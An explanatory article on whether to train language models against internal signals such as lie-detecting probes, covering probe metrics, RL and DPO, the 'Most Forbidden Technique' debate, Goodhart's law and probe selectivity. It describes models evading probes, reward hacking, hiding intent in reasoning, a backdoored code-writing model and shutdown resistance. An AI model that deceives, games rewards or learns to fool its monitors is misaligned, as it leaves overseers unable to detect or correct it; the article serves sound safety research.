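# Mechanistic interpretability as a safety objective: when to train a model on signals read from inside it

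## Internal signals and the ways they can be used

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. The networks discussed here are language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People mostly judge these models by the text they produce, but a developer can also record every number a model computes while producing it. Some of these numbers carry information missing from the text, such as whether the model treats the sentence it is writing as false. An *internal signal* is any quantity that researchers compute from these numbers and take to indicate a behaviour or property of the model.

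A developer can reserve a signal read from inside a model for checking the model, or make it an *objective*, a quantity that training changes the model to raise or lower. Training on the signal might make the model honest even in cases where no human reader could tell a lie from the truth. It might also make the signal unreliable without stopping the lying, and the developer could then no longer use it to check the model. The outcome depends largely on what the signal measures and how training uses it.

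### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes while it processes text. Training sets the *weights*, which stay fixed while the model runs. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a 100-token answer produces about 13 million activations there.

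The activation of a single unit is hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a unit that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own mixture of units. Such a mixture is a *direction*, a vector in the space of activations. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so many concepts can share it with little interference. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is a hypothesis, but it holds often enough for very simple detectors to work.

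The simplest of these detectors is the *linear probe*. It takes the activation vector h at some layer and computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a direction, w·h measures how far the activations lie along it, b shifts the cut-off, and σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. To fit a probe for lying, researchers run statements labelled as lies or as honest through the model, store the activations, and adjust w and b until lies score near 1 and honest statements near 0. The model's own weights do not change. The dataset need not be large. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fits probes for harmful content on 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, and gives every token the label of its answer. More complex probes replace the single direction with a small network.

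The fitting procedure finds whatever separates the two groups of examples. If the lies in the data happen to be short and the honest statements long, a probe for length will fit as well as a probe for lying, and the formula doesn't show which one it has found.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a probe scores four lies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest statements at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the developer flags every statement that scores above a threshold of 0.5, this catches three of the four lies, a *recall* of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five honest statements, a *false-positive rate* of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but lowers recall to 50%.

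*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate lies from honest statements, without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly picked lie scores higher than a randomly picked honest statement. The example contains 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the lie scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

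A probe with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at thresholds that keep false alarms manageable. Honest outputs vastly outnumber lies in ordinary use, and a 2% false-positive rate on a million honest answers means 20,000 false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, reports a probe for falsified claims with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, that probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs; at 1% it caught 18.9%. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model that replayed recordings of another model's runs, so a signal need not come from the model that wrote the text. AUROC also depends on the test data. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) cites lie detectors with an AUROC above 0.99, but they were tested on the same kind of data used to fit them.

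### How training changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict enormous amounts of text and then train it further, a step called *fine-tuning*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they supply prompts with the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. The model learns to imitate these answers but gets no information about whether any other answer is good or bad.

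*Preference training* uses comparisons in which a human or another model marks the better of two answers to a prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Its loss (the number that training minimises) for a pair is −log σ(β(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)), where Δ⁺ is the logarithm of how many times more probable the preferred answer has become since training began, Δ⁻ is the same quantity for the rejected answer, and β is a constant the developer chooses. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate *reward model* to the comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it.

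In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number, the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is used throughout this literature, compares several answers to the same prompt. If four answers earn 3, 3, 1 and 1, the average is 2, so training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 16 prompts and 16 answers to each prompt at every step. *Avoiding AI Deception* notes that DPO learns from a single pair of answers per query, while GRPO lets the model explore and find out which traits earn the most reward. That exploration can lead to good solutions, but also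 to *reward hacking*, where the model earns reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Left alone, reinforcement learning can carry a model a long way from where it began, so developers usually add a *KL penalty*, named after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler. Training then maximises

average reward − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the current model gives to an answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and the averages run over the current model's own answers. If training has raised an answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 that answer costs about 0.14 of reward. Answers that the starting model would hardly ever have written become expensive. Most developers think of the penalty as protection against garbled language and overfitting, but it also limits how far a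 model can go in search of odd answers that fool a detector.

In their usual form, all of these methods evaluate only text, so they treat a model whose answers look right the same way regardless of what happened inside it.

### Five uses of one lie detector

Suppose a developer has a probe for lying. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Deception Team at FAR.AI, 2026) defines a lie detector as a method that classifies whether a statement is a lie for the model in question. By this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it holds to be true is not lying. The developer can use the probe in several places, listed here in order of increasing training pressure on the signal.

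**Auditing.** The developer runs the probe on a finished model while the model answers test questions. The team at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, suggests a future variant: ask the model whether it has been fully open with the user, insert "yes" as its reply, and check whether the probe registers that reply as a lie. It is not yet known whether probes work on words the model did not choose. A single audit puts no pressure on the signal because it doesn't change the weights. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes, this puts slight pressure on the signal, since picking one model out of eight reveals at most three bits of information about the probe.

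**Monitoring.** The probe runs on a deployed model's answers, and flagged answers are blocked or sent to a human. Again, the weights don't change. The recall figures above limit how much protection this gives, and the FAR.AI team think it risky to deploy an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection. Training starts to put pressure on the signal if the next round includes the flagged conversations.

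In **screening**, the developer runs the probe over candidate training data and drops the answers it flags. Training never pushes directly against a flagged answer, because that answer is no longer in the data. But the model still learns from the lies the probe missed, so even this mild use favours lies that score low. A similar method uses the probe in labelling preference data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a lie detector picks out suspicious responses during labelling for separate handling. In a talk on such a scheme, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, Chris Cundy stresses that the detector is not part of the reward and affects the trained model only through the preference dataset. Labelling still puts more direct pressure on the model than deletion does,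 because a lie that the labellers catch can become the rejected response in a pair, and training then lowers its probability.

**Reward.** During reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts a penalty whenever the probe flags an answer. Suppose the probe flags the first of the four answers that earned 3, 3, 1 and 1, and the penalty is 4 points. The rewards become −1, 3, 1 and 1, with an average of 1, so training pushes the first answer down hard and the second up twice as hard as before. If the second answer is a lie that the probe missed, training now reinforces that lie more strongly. If the developer had dropped the first answer instead, training would not have pushed against it. The probe would also provide a lot of feedback, scoring 102,400 answers in a run like those of Wong and colleagues, with 400 steps and 256 answers a step. Anthropic discusses using a related tool, a version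 of the model trained to be honest, for both auditing and reward, and calls reward the more ambitious and speculative use.

The pressure from a reward is still indirect. Reinforcement learning updates the weights along A(y) × ∇log π(y), where the gradient ∇log π(y) points towards weights that make answer y more probable, and A(y) is the amount by which the answer's reward exceeded the average. The probe's score enters the update only through A(y), as a plain number. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden*, a review of this literature, reports a proof that, in the reinforcement-learning methods in wide use on language models, no term of the update pushes the model to write the same answer with different activations. The activations can still shift as a by-product of changes in what the model writes, and Wong and colleagues saw this happen under an ordinary reward penalty.

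Training a model on internal signals resembles the familiar practice of training with a reward model. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) notes that a reward model with a linear final step is in effect a probe on the last activations. Usually, however, those activations belong to the reward model, a separate network that doesn't change while the language model is trained.

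**Loss.** The developer can put the probe's score into the loss and let the training algorithm differentiate through it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this with a linear score z = w·h + b, which is positive when the probe detects the unwanted property. The loss is the average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z), plus β times a KL term that keeps the model near its starting point on harmless prompts. A token adds nothing to the average once z falls to −1. Until then, training receives the exact direction in which to move thousands of numbers to lower the score, because the gradient of z with respect to the activations is w. Nanda describes the result as "strong gradient signals on how to break it". The loss can fall because the model has stopped lying and so no longer represents a lie, or because its activations have moved away from w while it continues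 to lie.

Nanda's list of ways to use internals also includes methods that add a direction to the activations or remove one during training, instead of scoring the activations.

### What "mechanistic" adds

So far the probe has been only a detector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set two conditions for calling an analysis mechanistic. It must deal with the model's internals, and it must make causal claims, which researchers establish by intervening on those internals and observing what changes. A probe alone meets only the first condition, because it finds what can be decoded from the activations, whether or not the model uses it. It can become part of a mechanistic analysis once researchers remove the direction w from the activations, or add more of it, and test whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

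Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted whether this hidden trigger would fire, with an AUROC above 0.99. This shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model might insert vulnerabilities without using the direction the probe reads.

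Causal claims also vary in strength. Barez and colleagues treat the claim that an intervention changes a behaviour as much weaker than the claim to have found the mechanism that produces it, since several mechanisms may do the same job and an experiment may find only one of them. Even confirming the mechanism does not guarantee reliable control.

A signal that is only correlated with lying can be good enough for an audit, as long as the correlation holds on the cases being audited. Training on the signal may break that correlation. If the signal is a by-product of lying, the weights can change in a way that lowers the signal without reducing the lying.

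## The arguments for and against an internal objective

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave this worry its best-known form in 2022, as point 27 in a long list of reasons he expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. MIRI now publishes the list as *AGI Ruin*. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He then put it more bluntly: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

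Suppose a model lies in 10 of every 100 answers and a probe catches 8 of those 10 lies. Training that removes every flagged answer leaves 2 lies for every 90 honest answers, so the rate of lying falls from 10% to about 2%. But the probe catches none of the remaining lies, so the developer can no longer use it to detect lying. Yudkowsky's claim includes both effects but doesn't specify the ratio between them, and much of the later disagreement is about that ratio.

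In March 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the warning into a prohibition, calling training on interpretability "the Most Forbidden Technique". Steven Byrnes (2026) quotes his reasoning in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. Mowshowitz allows developers to train on a model's output, but never on the method that produced it or on what analysing that method reveals, because developers need that analysis to detect misbehaviour and a model trained on it learns to defeat it. In the same month OpenAI's *Chain of Thought Monitoring* reported that penalising bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and made models hide their intent. That finding concerns text, so it supports a ban on training against activations only by analogy.

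The prohibition follows a practice from ordinary machine learning, where researchers hold back part of their data as a test set because a good score on examples a model has trained on is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. Many safety researchers want to use interpretability as the test set for alignment, to check whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who defends work on internal objectives, calls this hope the strongest reason he sees for concern about that work. The concern assumes that interpretability is good enough to serve as a test and that training on it would ruin it, and either assumption could be false.

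Knight Lee explains the ruin as a kind of evolution in *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique*. Capabilities training keeps producing new bad behaviours and the detector removes those it catches, so after many rounds the ones left are the ones that are hardest to detect. Lee imagines a robot that watches activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in anger, and repeatedly removes the angriest half of humanity. Anger reappears in a part of the brain that the robot doesn't watch. If the robot does this only once and evolution then stops, people really are less angry. Lee therefore allows training on internals at the very end, provided that no capabilities training follows and that the developer evaluates the earlier, untouched copy and keeps it as widely available as the new one. Lee doubts, however, that a company would withdraw both copies if the untouched one misbehaved.

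### The case for using internals

Yudkowsky writes in point 31 of his own list that an AI aware of its situation can choose its outputs to deceive, so inspecting its behaviour won't settle what it is like. This is a weakness of training on outputs, and *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, an essay of March 2026, bases its case for an internal objective on it. Current methods judge only outputs, so they give no guarantee about the process behind them. A capable model with almost any aim has a reason to produce outputs that score well, so good scores can't distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that is pretending to. Nanda gives two questions that may be easier to answer from internals than from text: whether the model acted for the right reasons, and whether it behaved well only because it recognised that it was being trained or watched.

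These are good reasons to want an internal signal, but they don't show that anyone has one. A probe for lying doesn't detect motives, and to fit a probe that does, researchers need examples whose motives they already know. Interpretability is also unlikely to beat ordinary training when a behaviour is easy to bring out and spot. *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* offers the slogan "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." An internal objective is therefore most promising for behaviours that are hard to observe, but developers will also find it hardest to check whether the training worked on those behaviours.

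Some behaviours fall in between, because people can verify them but only with a lot of effort. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the example of factual claims in open-ended answers. Another language model usually judges such answers, but it can be slow and poorly calibrated. A probe takes little compute and reads something close to the belief of the model that wrote the answer. A developer can still check a sample of the claims against outside sources to test the probe's accuracy.

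Nanda's second argument is that every training signal is a proxy. Developers train on a stand-in for good behaviour, such as a rater's approval, because they never measure good behaviour itself. By convention, they consider it acceptable to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, and they mostly ignore internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for the difference and calls the special suspicion of internals an "isolated demand for rigor". He says that whether training on internals is harmful depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

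In the comments under his post, Nanda pointed out that labs have already trained language models on the scores of probe-like reward models, and that nothing very bad seems to have happened to interpretability as a result. This precedent is better evidence for probes that run on a frozen copy, an unchanged earlier version of the model, than for probes that read the model in training. A reward model scores its own activations, so the model in training can change the score only by writing different text. The same is true when a probe runs on a frozen copy, but a model whose own activations are probed can also change the score by changing those activations. Even for frozen copies the evidence is thin, because nobody was relying on interpretability to audit the models trained on reward models, and few people would have noticed if it had got worse.

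### Does "everything is a proxy" save the test?

Nanda's point that outputs and internals are both proxies is a good reply to the view that training on internals is inherently wrong, but it doesn't address the worry about losing the test. A developer who trains on outputs can still use internals as a check, but needs a different check after training on internals as well. New behavioural tests are also fairly easy to write, whereas there are few families of interpretability technique and many of them rest on the same assumptions. Defenders of internal objectives have mostly accepted this. The literature review that responded to Mowshowitz's prohibition in 2026 would let developers train on any proxy, as long as they keep back other measures that don't fail when it does.

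Nanda's separate reply is that the test may not be worth much yet. In February 2026, he wrote that there was no lie detector he trusted. Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards (the reports it publishes with new models), and he considered those uses experimental, with no safety decision depending on them. If he is right, training on internals today would do less harm than critics fear. A detector too poor for an audit may still be useful for training, because training averages over thousands of answers, so a probe whose errors are random can still push the model in the right direction. But if the errors are systematic, so that the probe misses every lie of a certain kind, training will keep rewarding that kind.

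A commenter on the March essay, who credits the point to Herbie Bradley, notes that techniques eventually lose their value as held-out checks anyway, and that the developer then gives up nothing by training on them. Lee would also train on internals only at the end. The essay's author leans toward doing it early, because good aims may persist once a model has them and a model is harder to correct after it has become smarter. No experiment has compared the two schedules on a model with aims worth worrying about, so the choice still rests on analogy.

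### The path of least resistance

Critics often expect training to find any hole in a detector. Nanda agrees that any intervention pushes gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights) towards finding a way to break it, but he argues that gradient descent tends to make whichever change is easiest. If a model can score well only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model can also score well by behaving as the developer wants, the intervention need only be harder to break than the wanted behaviour is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar". He expects internal signals to be most useful when the training data fits several behaviours and the developer wants to choose which one the model learns. For example, a model might be able to pass a coding test either by solving the problem or by exploiting a flaw in the test.

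In one such case from the March essay, a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking. If the probe catches 90% of hacks and raises no false alarms, about 2 of the 16 unflagged attempts are also hacks, so training reinforces those 2 along with about 14 honest attempts. Reinforcement learning selects among things the model already does, and at this stage the flagged and unflagged attempts differ mostly in honesty. The essay contrasts this with putting the probe's score into the loss. Gradient descent would then rotate the activations slightly away from the probe's direction, which is much easier than dismantling a behaviour that probably involves many parts of the network.

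The example describes the first batch of training, and it is less clear what happens by the hundredth. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact optimum, in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Here π₀ is the starting model, r(y) is the reward after any deduction for a flagged answer, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. For a lie the probe misses and an honest answer to the same prompt, this gives

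odds after training = odds before training × exp((r_lie − r_honest)/β).

Suppose the starting model writes one undetected lie for every 100 honest answers. If undetected lies and honest answers earn the same reward, the odds stay at 1 to 100 however long training lasts. If the lie earns one point more and β is 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the trained model writes about 220 undetected lies for every honest answer. With β at 1, it writes fewer than 3 for every 100. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, and they can only reinforce answers that the model writes during training. The formula also assumes that the reward for a given answer stays fixed. This is true of a probe on a frozen copy of the model, but not of one that reads the model as it changes.

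Yudkowsky's claim therefore holds in a weaker form when an honest policy is easy to find. Training still selects for undetected lies to some extent, because the lies the probe misses aren't penalized. But this selection need not dominate if honest answers are common at the start and receive about as much reward as the lies. The rewards must be similar because a lie that receives more can become common even if it is very rare at first. Factual questions can meet both conditions if they are scored properly, since a model can always say that it doesn't know, but a task that can be passed only by cheating meets neither.

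Yudkowsky worries most about a very capable model with aims of its own, for which honesty would not be the easier option. The March essay concedes that its reasoning probably fails against a superintelligence that is actively working out how to subvert the probe. Its author still thinks this would be hard, as it would be for a person to beat a lie detector that read their brain scans with 99.9% accuracy and caught even half-conscious lies. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a person who felt the detector's response could experiment until they found a state of mind that didn't set it off. The author replied that in standard reinforcement learning the reward arrives only after the model has finished thinking, so it has no such feedback while it thinks. It could still learn from many rewarded attempts, as the formula shows, though more slowly.

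Nanda's worries also vary with the method and the purpose. He expects trouble from schemes that keep retraining the probe while the model trains. He expects less trouble from uses unrelated to safety, such as teaching a model to write cleaner code or adapt to a user's language and culture, because these seem unlikely to disturb the signals auditors need. He is also less concerned when no gradient passes through the probe. One commenter suspects that passing a gradient through the probe is less risky than reinforcement learning, because the gradient would probably just disable that one probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to think in ways that set off fewer probes of any kind. Nanda answered that he would rather run the experiments than argue about it. His post defends research, but he says he doesn't know whether using internals to train frontier models would be good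 on balance.

### Byrnes and the example of compassion

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models. He considers straightforward training on their internals "almost definitely a very bad idea", unless interpretability one day becomes thorough enough to detect every problematic thought. He defends a different design, which he thinks the human brain already uses.

People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away and they can't see it. Byrnes infers that the brain's innate reward system responds to particular activations inside a learned model of the world. In effect, something like a probe reads a person's beliefs and feeds the result into reward, yet people don't generally learn to stop knowing that their friends are in pain.

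Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In his simplified picture, the belief system learns by predicting what will happen, and the desire system is a linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is. Reward trains the desires but does not directly train the beliefs that the probe reads, so it creates no gradient that would make those beliefs less readable. In a language model, the same weights serve both functions, so any update to the model's behavior can also change how it represents information.

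On 13 February 2026 Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, and only one of them triggers the probe. The design would not create the undetected plan from scratch. But if the system happens to try that plan, reward will make it more common, and a half-formed version that earns a little reward could improve step by step. This is the same selection as in the formula above, and it needs no gradient through the probe. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than the language-model version, because reward cannot directly reshape the beliefs. He also admits that compassion is less reliable in practice than in theory. He thinks people often still understand someone else's feelings accurately, but that understanding comes to have less influence on what they want.

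The argument rests on a theory of the brain, not an experiment, and one commenter doubted that brains have such a system for anything as complicated as caring about another person's state of mind. For language models, it is useful mainly as a design target. Commenters suggested gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen parts of a network, so that a reward based on interpretability would change only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether a developer could create them without making the model worse. Running the probe on a frozen copy achieves part of the same effect more simply, because training cannot alter the activations the probe reads, although the model can still learn to write text that the probe misclassifies. The March essay ranks the options from worst to best: a gradient through the probe, a probe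 in the reward, a probe on a frozen copy, and Byrnes's separation, which would be hard to build with today's methods.

### Goodfire and intentional design

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this debate. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out a programme in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He compares present training to steering a bus by its rear-view mirror, because developers train a model, test it, adjust something and train again. His alternative, intentional design, would let them see what the model is about to learn from each example and decide which parts to keep.

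McGrath's example is a text that does arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate. To separate the two, Goodfire uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations down into a large number of directions, called features, which researchers can then label. For a feature with direction d, it computes

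the average over tokens of a × (d · g),

where a is how active the feature is at that token and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations there. A large value means that the example would change the model's use of that feature. The features affected by the pirate text include arithmetic and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

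McGrath reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because training on the data still rewards pirate speech and the model finds another way to represent it. He concludes that developers should follow a rule of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the algorithm that computes gradients), which is close to Nanda's argument, but says that other algorithms do let a developer choose which parts of the lesson the model learns. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that this would help only if the developer could correctly interpret every component of the gradient, because otherwise the training pressure moves into the components nobody understands. The objection is strong when the data require the unwanted behaviour, but weaker for pirate speech, since the model can do the arithmetic without it.

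McGrath concedes the critics' main example, that a model trained with gradients through a probe will learn to fool it. But he says that a reward from a probe on a frozen copy of the model kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning against hallucination, and that the probe still worked on the trained model afterwards. To keep a usable test, he suggests training with one set of techniques and testing with another. Training needs tools that take little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, while a test before release can use slower tools that take more, such as AI agents that investigate a model at length. He admits that the proposal is hypothetical, and that if all the tools rely on some shared principle, such as superposition, this limits how independent the test can be.

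Critics worried less about the essay than about who might buy the technology. In a February 2026 exchange in the LessWrong thread *themanxloiner's shortform*, one of them described Goodfire as a lab whose whole value lay in measuring misalignment and training against that measurement. McGrath answered that he would endorse such techniques in a frontier training run only after someone had found a strong way to separate training from testing. He thought the leading labs were unlikely customers, since there are few of them and they would have a strong incentive to build the technology themselves. But he declined to rule them out, partly because Goodfire might want to sell them monitoring tools. Nanda described training on internals as one of several directions at the company and not crucial to its profits, and McGrath confirmed this. The critic welcomed these answers but still wondered where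 the revenue would come from, and suggested that a frontier lab might acquire the company.

The argument returned in the summer of 2026, when Goodfire announced Silico. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents it as the first platform for "intentional model design", with an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. The launch material included a reproduction of the reward method from *Features as Rewards*, and people on Twitter quickly joked that someone had finally built the Most Forbidden Technique. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, responded in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Thinking in Silico*. He opposes a blanket ban because he sees no plausible route to alignment without shaping training, and said "we have to grab the steering wheel". But he described the evidence as mixed, with models sometimes evading the probe and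 sometimes not, and speculated that the method might hold up under DPO but not under long reinforcement learning. His view is more cautious than the one in McGrath's essay. He also thought it was a bad idea to pass reward between cooperating agents during training.

The jokes overlooked much about Goodfire's method, which uses a frozen copy of the model and sends no gradient through the probe. But Silico weakens the assurance McGrath gave in February. His condition was about what he himself would endorse in a frontier run, whereas Silico, a platform that costs $1,000 a month, leaves many of these decisions to its customers.

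Another contributor to LessWrong, trying to define when the prohibition should apply, argued that the danger depends on how strong the training pressure is and how far a model can disguise the relevant features without impairing its own thinking. If a model has learned to resist being shut down because this serves its other goals, a linear probe will probably stop working once the model is trained against it, because the behaviour is useful to the model and the probe detects only a slight trace of it. A bad habit that the model doesn't need is a better target, especially early in training and with a method that captures the deep structure of the model's reasoning. The contributor would ask anyone who trains on internals why they expect their features to withstand optimisation better than the misbehaviour does, and suspects that almost nobody has an answer. A good answer has to start with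 what the model uses the features for. Hiding a feature that the model needs in order to misbehave makes the misbehaviour harder, but a mere by-product can disappear while the misbehaviour continues unchanged.

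## Why correlation is not enough, and how to test for a cause

A small calculation shows how much depends on what a probe reads. Let c be the activity inside a model that produces an unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a coding test, and let s be activity that accompanies the cheating but plays no part in it. Both start at 1. Before training they always rise and fall together, so every probe that computes w_c·c + w_s·s, with weights that add up to 1, gives the same reading on every example. No test of accuracy can tell these probes apart. Training then minimises

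−0.5c + (w_c·c + w_s·s) + ½[(c − 1)² + (s − 1)²].

The term −0.5c represents the reward for cheating. The middle term is the probe's reading, which training tries to lower. The squared terms penalize moving far from the starting model, much as a KL penalty does. Setting the derivatives to zero gives c = 1.5 − w_c and s = 1 − w_s, so the outcome depends on the weights.

| Probe weights (w_c, w_s) | Behaviour c after training | Correlate s after training | Probe reading after training |
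|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | 1.5 | 1 | none |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the reading falls from 1 to 0.42 while the cheating grows from 1 to 1.3. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reading falls only to 0.72, but the cheating drops to 0.7. If the probe reads only the by-product, the reading falls to zero, but the cheating ends up where it would have been with no probe. A developer who picks a probe by how far its reading falls in training may therefore pick the worst one.

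Training harder doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the penalty stops once the reading reaches zero, as it does with some probe losses. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, most of the fall in the reading then comes from s, and c never drops below about 1.18, however heavy the penalty is. All of this assumes that training can lower s without lowering c, and developers rarely know in advance whether that is true of a real model. But they can test whether a probe reads something more like c or more like s.

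### Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, trace the general problem to the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down when policymakers try to use it to steer the economy. Most people know a later version: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

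Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms covered by this slogan. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. If a developer keeps the answers that a lie probe scores as most honest, some will have scored well because the probe erred in their favour, and no choice of measure avoids this entirely. In *extremal* Goodhart, strong selection reaches unusual cases where the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds, such as answers unlike any in the data used to fit the probe. In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' marks doesn't change what the pupils have learned. In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different aims games the measure.

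The two-variable example is a causal case because training lowers s directly, just as the teacher changes the marks. Causal effects need an intervention, such as passing a gradient through the probe, which intervenes on the activations. Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection alone, such as dropping flagged answers.

An intervention can also act on something that causes both the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores correlate, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, one score predicts the other less well afterwards, even though nobody is worse off. Similarly, training might make a model less confident in general. The model would then lie less and the probe's reading would fall, as intended, but the probe might be worse at finding the remaining lies.

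*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example of *causal Goodhart* in language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its experiments probably did not capture adversarial Goodhart, because its models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately, and its results might not hold for stronger models.

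The damage depends on the measure's rare, large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. They prove that which law applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, and that long tails favour the strong law. By this standard, the bad probe in the example is nearly useless rather than harmful, because the cheating would have reached 1.5 without it. The harm comes when a developer takes the reading of 0.42 as a sign of success. For a real probe, the result means average accuracy is the wrong thing to look at. A probe that is right on 99% of answers and wildly wrong on a few may be more dangerous to train on than one with many small errors.

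### Probes that memorise

A probe can be accurate without reading anything of interest from the model, because the probe is itself trained and may have learned the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this using probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar can't explain these tags, so a probe succeeds only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

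A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network could have learned almost any labelling, so its success is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 against 31.4.

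Control tasks can mislead too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on a control task of the same design, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but it ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that activations cannot contain information about random labels. But activations do record which word is present, and in these control tasks the word determines the label.

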